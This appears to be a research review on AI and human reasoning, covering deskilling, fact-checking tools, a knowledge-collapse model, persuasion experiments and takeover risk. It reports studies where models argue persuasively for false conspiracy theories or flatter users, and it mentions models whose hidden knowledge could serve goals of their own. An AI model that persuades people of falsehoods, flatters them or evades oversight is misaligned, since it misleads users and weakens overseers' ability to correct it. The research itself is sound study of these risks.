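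Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. In their trial with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain things. AI can evidently help or harm learning, most likely depending on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. But as Fan points out, no trial has randomly assigned how much thinking people do, only what kind of AI they get.

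These trials mostly studied people who were learning. Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is mainly observational. The best-known example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. A drop of a fifth would be serious if the AI caused it, but nobody randomized the patients, so the two periods may have differed in other ways.

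Other observational work has the same weakness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse at critical thinking, but people who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in how newer cohorts of competitive programmers practise that is consistent with AI use, but acknowledges that the data can't show that AI caused the shift.

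#### Tests of fact-checking tools

At least one experiment has tested a tool similar to those Forethought proposes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the right answer. Afterwards, they judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they had it. By week four, their accuracy without it was 15.3% lower than at the start.

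This is worrying, but it's one small study, and each unaided test used only four new items per person. It measured the decline between weeks, not against people who never had the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain some of it. But the study probably understates the danger that people who have stopped checking will miss a real tool's mistakes. The researchers removed the 6 items out of 55 that the AI had misjudged, so people practised with a tool that was almost always right.

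*Althea* (2026) describes a fact-checking system built to examine the same problem, with two AI-assisted versions and two comparison groups, one of which did no fact-checking. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a standard procedure for such tests. Nobody seems to have run such a test on Community Notes, reliability scores or provenance tracing, or to have tested whether any of these tools makes people's errors more alike.

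#### How much trust a model deserves

People over-rely on an AI when they accept its output more often than its accuracy warrants, so how much reliance is too much depends on the model. It depends partly on how often the model guesses, instead of declining to answer, on questions it can't get right. Published tests by the firm Artificial Analysis show that some leading models guess on most of these questions.

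Imagine two models that can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first guesses wrongly 18 times, the second guesses wrongly three times, and both otherwise decline to answer. About 20% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 4% of the second's. Both may sound equally confident, but a user who believes every answer would be fairly safe only with the second. An epistemic tool should therefore display the track record of the model it runs on, because a general habit of trusting or distrusting AI will be wrong for some models.

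### Could shared knowledge collapse?

Deskilling might not matter much to someone who always has a good AI available, but it could still matter to everybody else. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, using a mathematical model.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge. People choose how much effort to put into learning about their own case, and that effort also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix their own program, but may also post the solution on a public forum. Each contribution is too small a part of the total to motivate anyone to make the effort. General knowledge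 also goes out of date as the world changes.

Now an AI arrives that gives good advice about individual cases. People sensibly put in less effort, and so add less to the shared stock. As general knowledge shrinks, learning about one's own case becomes less useful too, and effort falls again. If X is the accuracy of general knowledge, c is what people add in each period and Σ² is how much the world changes, then

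next period's X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + c))

In an invented example with Σ² at 0.05, a stock of 4 stays at 4 if people add 1 each period. If AI advice cuts their contributions to 0.5, the stock drops to about 3.7 after one period. It would eventually settle at about 2.9 if contributions stayed at 0.5, but in the model contributions keep falling as the stock falls.

The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort would cut effort by less than about a third (an elasticity below four), better AI reduces general knowledge without destroying it. Above that threshold, there is a tipping point below which knowledge dwindles to nothing, and a sufficiently accurate AI causes collapse from any starting point. An elasticity above four is a very strong response, and compulsory training in professions such as medicine would probably keep people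 well below it.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that welfare first rises and then falls as AI advice becomes more accurate. They therefore propose withholding AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, and then permanently capping the advice's accuracy by adding noise. The first step is unnecessary if knowledge is already well above the tipping point. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) adds that other ways of reducing reliance on AI might also work.

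A cap would be hard to defend to a patient who gets worse advice because of it, and it would also be hard to set. When collapse is a trap and very many people share what they learn, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that guarantees collapse, so a regulator who overestimated the best level by a quarter could cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent.

The model is purely theoretical, and its basic version assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That is already false in fields such as mathematics, where AI systems produce new proofs that software can check. In an extension where AI does contribute, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and on Wikipedia has declined where ChatGPT is a good substitute.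 Some of the questions people no longer post may already have been answered.

The model is partly encouraging for epistemic tools, because better sharing of what people learn always improves welfare there and makes collapse less likely. Public notes and provenance tracing both improve sharing. A private assistant that tells each user what to conclude is closer to the harmful case. But even public tools may discourage contributors. The number of displayed notes from everyone except X's own AI writer appears to have fallen, which may be an early sign of this.

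### Experts, evidence and hints

One reply is that people have always relied on experts. Gooen compares handing strategic questions to AI with leaving computer hardware to electrical engineers, which has worked very well even though hardly anyone understands the circuits. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the point that nobody has time to master every subject.

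The comparison works best where mistakes show up quickly. A badly designed computer crashes, but a bad forecast about the effects of a policy in twenty years may go unnoticed until it's too late to act on the mistake. Engineers also check each other's work, but a second opinion from a copy of the same model is worth much less. Marchal and colleagues accept that reliance on AI could erode skills. They want AI systems whose claims people can test and trace to a source, and "knowledge sanctuaries" designed to protect human resilience.

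Tools could also show evidence instead of verdicts. This probably helps, but Rani and colleagues' chatbot presented evidence, and its users still got worse at judging news on their own. Rani and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people defer more, because the answer looked more authoritative. Provenance tracing may do better if it gets readers to read the original source.

A more promising reply is that some designs preserve learning, as the maths tutor that gave hints seems to have done. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand less work to an AI assistant when they get feedback on their own thinking. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures.

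Making people think harder isn't enough, though. In another trial Fan describes, by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, the odds of students revising their work were about three times higher when the AI told them what to change than when it only prompted them to reflect. A mixture of the two worked best. Having users commit to an answer first doesn't seem to be enough either, since Rani and colleagues' participants judged every item before the chatbot replied.

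Teaching also takes time, and most people who see a note under a post just want to know whether the post is true. Many of them would never have checked it themselves, so they have little skill to lose. The skills of journalists, researchers and the volunteers who rate notes matter much more, because everyone else depends on them. If raters ask a chatbot whether an AI-written note is correct, the note could get as many human ratings as before, but with those ratings reflecting far less independent judgement.

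## Does the work favour truth over persuasion, and safety over capabilities?

A note rater who asks a chatbot for advice may come away better informed, or merely persuaded. Research that improves one ability often improves the other, so the agenda needs differential progress, meaning that protective abilities advance faster than dangerous ones. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought makes three comparisons of this kind:

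- Asymmetric persuasion compares how well an AI persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of anything.
- Understanding versus building compares an AI's usefulness for work like forecasting and policy analysis with its usefulness for creating new technology, including better AI.
- Aligned capabilities compares the knowledge that developers can apply to their own goals with the knowledge that an AI can apply to its own.

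Improving truth-seeking or safety isn't enough if the same work improves persuasion or capabilities more. If a project made AI twice as good at persuading people of truths but three times as good at persuading them of falsehoods, its makers could accurately report the first improvement while making the overall problem worse.

### Persuading people of true and false claims

An AI system can be trained to find persuasive arguments using only records of what people believed before and after each conversation. These records don't show whether the beliefs are true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, and whoever ran it could choose the conclusion it argued for. A model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, and the system used it to pick the most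 persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. This raised the opinion shift produced by a small, freely available model from about 6 percentage points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

That test was part of three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

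Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation runs out of good ones.

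Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions, so their results can't show whether people ended up with truer beliefs. Research on conspiracy theories comes closer to showing this. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers describe a theory and their evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

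The result held up when Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 new people in *Just the Facts*, removing possible causes one at a time. They told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation to others as a debate, and replaced it for others with a single tailored message. The effect survived all of these changes, and shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. This is encouraging for epistemic tools, although a public note can't respond to each reader's own reasons as the AI's messages did.

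#### Arguing for the conspiracy

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, in points on a 0-100 scale. A ratio above 1 means the AI was better at reducing belief than at increasing it.

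| Model | Fall when the AI argued against | Rise when the AI argued for | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 11.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 0.9 |

About nine in ten of these theories were false, so truth seems to have had no consistent advantage by default. In 2024 Finnveden cited the "web of lies" evaluation, in which models were significantly better at persuading people of true things. The newer results make that finding look much less dependable.

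Some other results favoured truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Correcting the AI's false claims straight afterwards left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. The largest difference was in what people said they would post. The share willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after people heard the case against it, while hearing the case for it had little effect. These were mock posts, but the result matters for Forethought's argument about honesty, which depends on what people say in public.

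As a safeguard, the experiments also tested telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This made it almost two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but barely changed how well it debunked them. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy theory, and often argued against it instead. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was asked to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

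So developers can build an AI that favours the truth, but a propagandist can leave out the instruction or choose a different model. Facts can also mislead. In the most accurate quarter of the standard GPT-4o's conversations, arguing for a conspiracy still raised belief in it by 11.5 points. A tool that checks claims one by one would miss much of this, but Forethought's rhetoric highlighter, which looks for misleading uses of evidence, might do better.

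Some of the agenda's research could help manipulators too. Finnveden wants experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth and which mislead them. One example is Tom Davidson's proposal to train AIs to manipulate people, so that people can learn to recognise the techniques. A list of techniques that work would also interest manipulators. But manipulators can already do what Hackenburg and colleagues did, because changes in belief are easy to measure. So defenders have more to learn from such research, provided it produces ways to detect manipulation as well as a more persuasive model.

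### When nobody can check the answer

People may learn to discount an AI that keeps misleading them, but only if they find out the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Each participant discussed five questions with an adviser. In some groups the adviser was an AI that had argued for the right answer every time, and in others it was an AI that had argued for the wrong answer every time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

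The questions were short and deliberately difficult, and participants couldn't look anything up. But people who ask an AI about the long-term effects of a policy are often in a similar position.

A tool's developers may be no better than its users at judging whether its answers are sound. Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the preferred one. If those people pick the sounder answer 90% of the time, training pushes the model towards sound answers. But if they can't tell the difference and pick it half the time, their choices contain no information about soundness, and training can reward only the other things they like, such as confidence or agreement with their own views. Epistemic misalignment could arise this way without anyone intending it.

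#### Forecasting

Forecasting mostly avoids this problem because forecasts can be checked against what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 95% can expect about 0.27. The forecaster who says 95% may well sound more impressive, but will do worse over many such questions. Forethought therefore worries less about misalignment in forecasting tools.

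Forecasts about the distant future are harder to score. Finnveden suggests using questions that resolve within a year to learn which kinds of argument tend to be right, then applying the lessons to longer-range questions. But arguments that succeed over twelve months might fail over twenty years. Developers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about events since then. That requires dating the text reliably, which is hard because old web pages often contain later edits.

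#### Conceptual research

Conceptual research has no equivalent of the Brier score, which measures forecasts against outcomes. Forethought gives the example of whether digital minds are conscious. A mistake could lead people to hand the future to machines that feel nothing, or to mistreat machines that do feel, and no later event would clearly reveal the error. Readers are also bad at telling whether a clarification that satisfies them has clarified anything.

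Having another AI grade the work may only shift the problem to the grader. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research, and its *Grant Proposal* describes a pilot in which GPT-5.2 Pro rated 55 papers. The model's ratings correlated moderately with the experts' (about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion). It placed one paper on forest regeneration at the 87th percentile, while the experts placed it at the 50th. The Unjournal also had an AI judge whether AI and human reviewers had found the same flaws. For one paper, it rated two criticisms a 90% match, though they concerned entirely different errors. These are early results, and The Unjournal acknowledges that expert reviews aren't ground truth either.

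### Understanding the world and building technology

The capabilities objection is that calibration, careful reasoning and research skill are general abilities, so a model that is better at judging which policy will work is probably also better at judging which AI experiment to run. If dangerous AI arrives sooner as a result, decision-makers have less time to act on their improved beliefs.

Finnveden thinks developers can separate understanding from building to some extent. Building usually has faster feedback and more precise mathematics, and it breaks more easily into specialised parts. Understanding a political question means combining messy information from many fields and correcting for bias. Methods that help with understanding may therefore help less with building. Finnveden admits there are exceptions, and isn't confident that favouring understanding is good even where it's possible.

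The same difference in feedback suggests that AI will favour building unless someone intervenes. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* reports this argument from Wei Dai, who says that AI's abilities lean even more than people's towards short tasks with easily checked answers, and that models are worse than humans at philosophy. The essay suggests that one reason is that much recent progress comes from training that rewards correct final answers. Saying "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so the model never gains by admitting doubt. Nor does it gain by pointing out that a question is confused, which is often the most useful thing a philosopher can do. Science may suffer too, according to *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, because testing a theory can take decades.

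The evidence from 2026 mostly fits Wei Dai's argument. Examples include AI's new mathematical proofs and persuasion, where researchers can measure a change of mind within minutes. Forecasting has improved a lot, but mainly on questions that resolve soon. The Unjournal's pilot is a partial exception, because a correlation of 0.5 with experts is useful, but it doesn't show how fast AI's research judgement is improving. Nobody seems to have measured progress in philosophy well enough to compare it with progress in coding.

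If Wei Dai is right, the agenda is more necessary, because ordinary commercial progress won't fix the neglected fields. It may also be more dangerous, because one way to improve reasoning where data are scarce is to build models that learn much more from each example, and such models would probably speed up progress in other AI capabilities too. Collecting expert judgements in a particular field, or building software around existing models, should carry less of this risk.

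#### Would companies build it anyway?

Following Finnveden's rule against building what industry will build better makes the work somewhat less likely to speed up AI development. Companies pay well for anything that helps them develop better models, so work they ignore probably wouldn't speed it up much, unless they have overlooked it.

His other rule, against working on problems that more computing power will solve, offers much less protection, because its purpose is to avoid wasted effort. Finnveden likes methods that improve as computing power grows, and so do people trying to make AI more capable. The forecasting-question project he favours would also produce training data for general reasoning. He also wants developers to try training models on text in chronological order, and says this might make them more capable because they couldn't rely on memorisation. But he advises against research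 on training models with synthetic data, because it would help capabilities too much and others will do it anyway.

In reply, Ozzie Gooen proposes improving AI's judgement gradually. A system twice as good as the best human thinkers at strategic analysis, and safer to take advice from, would be better than relying on them, and its users could ask it whether to go further. Gooen is much less sure that a system a hundred times as good would be safe. Early versions could be slow and expensive, with little power to act, and Gooen expects most people to take a long time to trust them.

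Going slowly does give people a chance to notice mistakes. But whether to build a stronger system is itself a long-range question without quick feedback, so the adviser's judgement on it would be hard to verify. A company that dislikes the advice could also ignore it and keep the methods.

#### What funders say

In its *Request for Proposals*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It acknowledged that the work might speed up progress in AI capabilities by producing training data or giving developers new benchmarks to beat. It judged the net effect "more likely to be positive", citing the small scale of the funding and its focus on particular tasks instead of fundamental improvements to models. It expected companies to reduce obvious factual errors by themselves, but to leave subtler faults that don't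 hurt sales, such as mild flattery, which often pleases customers.

This isn't fully independent support for Finnveden, who had substantial input into the document. Some of the reasoning is also in tension with the agenda. Finnveden values good benchmarks because they can inspire developers to work on an ability for years, but a benchmark could speed up AI in the same way. The Unjournal promised Coefficient Giving that it would do no general capabilities work, and its project looks low-risk, but it would publish a benchmark that any developer could use.

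Coefficient Giving closed the call in February 2026, said it would fund fewer projects than planned, and wound down its Forecasting Fund in March. It didn't give concern about capabilities as a reason in the notices. It still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, and AI for epistemics was still on its list of interests that March, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a University of Washington research centre.

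Other funders see faster research as a benefit. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers AI that automates scientific research and AI that forecasts technological change. Its goals are to accelerate discovery and to help people steer AI. A project could qualify while helping people build technology far more than it helps them understand it.

### Abilities that developers can direct

An AI may learn things that its developers can't extract from it. Finnveden's example is a model trained to predict share prices, which might develop a sophisticated understanding of the economy while its developers see only a list of prices. If such a model had goals of its own, it could use that understanding in ways they couldn't anticipate.

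Several kinds of safety research address this gap. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, and research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to get a model to report the information it has. Finnveden considers this some of the agenda's best work because it bears on all three comparisons. People could demand an argument they can spot-check before believing an AI, which would make it harder to persuade them of false claims. The methods should also help most where feedback is poor, which favours understanding over building.

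Debate is a form of oversight in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded judges more often when they argued for what they already believed. That is useful if those beliefs are accurate. But the arguments models made against their own beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings, so a judge who rewards the better-looking argument could still reward the wrong one.

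Better oversight methods also make AI more useful to whoever controls it. Finnveden writes that they draw out stronger abilities "towards arbitrary goals", and a company's goal may be to build the next model faster. He expects training on tasks such as forecasting to narrow the gap between what a model knows and what people can get from it, but he isn't fully confident, because the same training also adds to what the model knows.

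### A break-even calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of an AI takeover is 10% and that sound beliefs among decision-makers would halve it. Giving all of them sound beliefs would then remove 5 percentage points of risk. If a project closes 2% of the gap between their present beliefs and sound ones, and the benefit is proportional, it removes

10% × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 percentage points

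The project does more harm than good if it speeds up AI enough to add more than 0.1 points of risk. If each month of speed-up adds 0.2 points, another invented figure, that threshold is a speed-up of about 15 days.

This shows a weakness in the reply that companies will do the work anyway. Suppose 80% of both the benefit and the speed-up would have happened without the project. The benefit the project causes falls to 0.02 points, and the speed-up it causes also falls by 80%. But the speed-up needed to cancel the benefit falls in proportion, to three days, so a harmful project is still harmful, though less so. Coefficient Giving's point about modest funding has the same limitation. The type of work matters more, because it can change the benefit without changing the speed-up by the same proportion.

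Nobody has measured any of the quantities in this calculation. Estimates of takeover risk are judgements, and the halving just rounds Finnveden's guess. The persuasion experiments measured changes in belief among online volunteers discussing conspiracy theories and politics, which is weak evidence of how far a tool would correct a minister's view of AI. The speed-up is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what AI companies would have discovered without the project.
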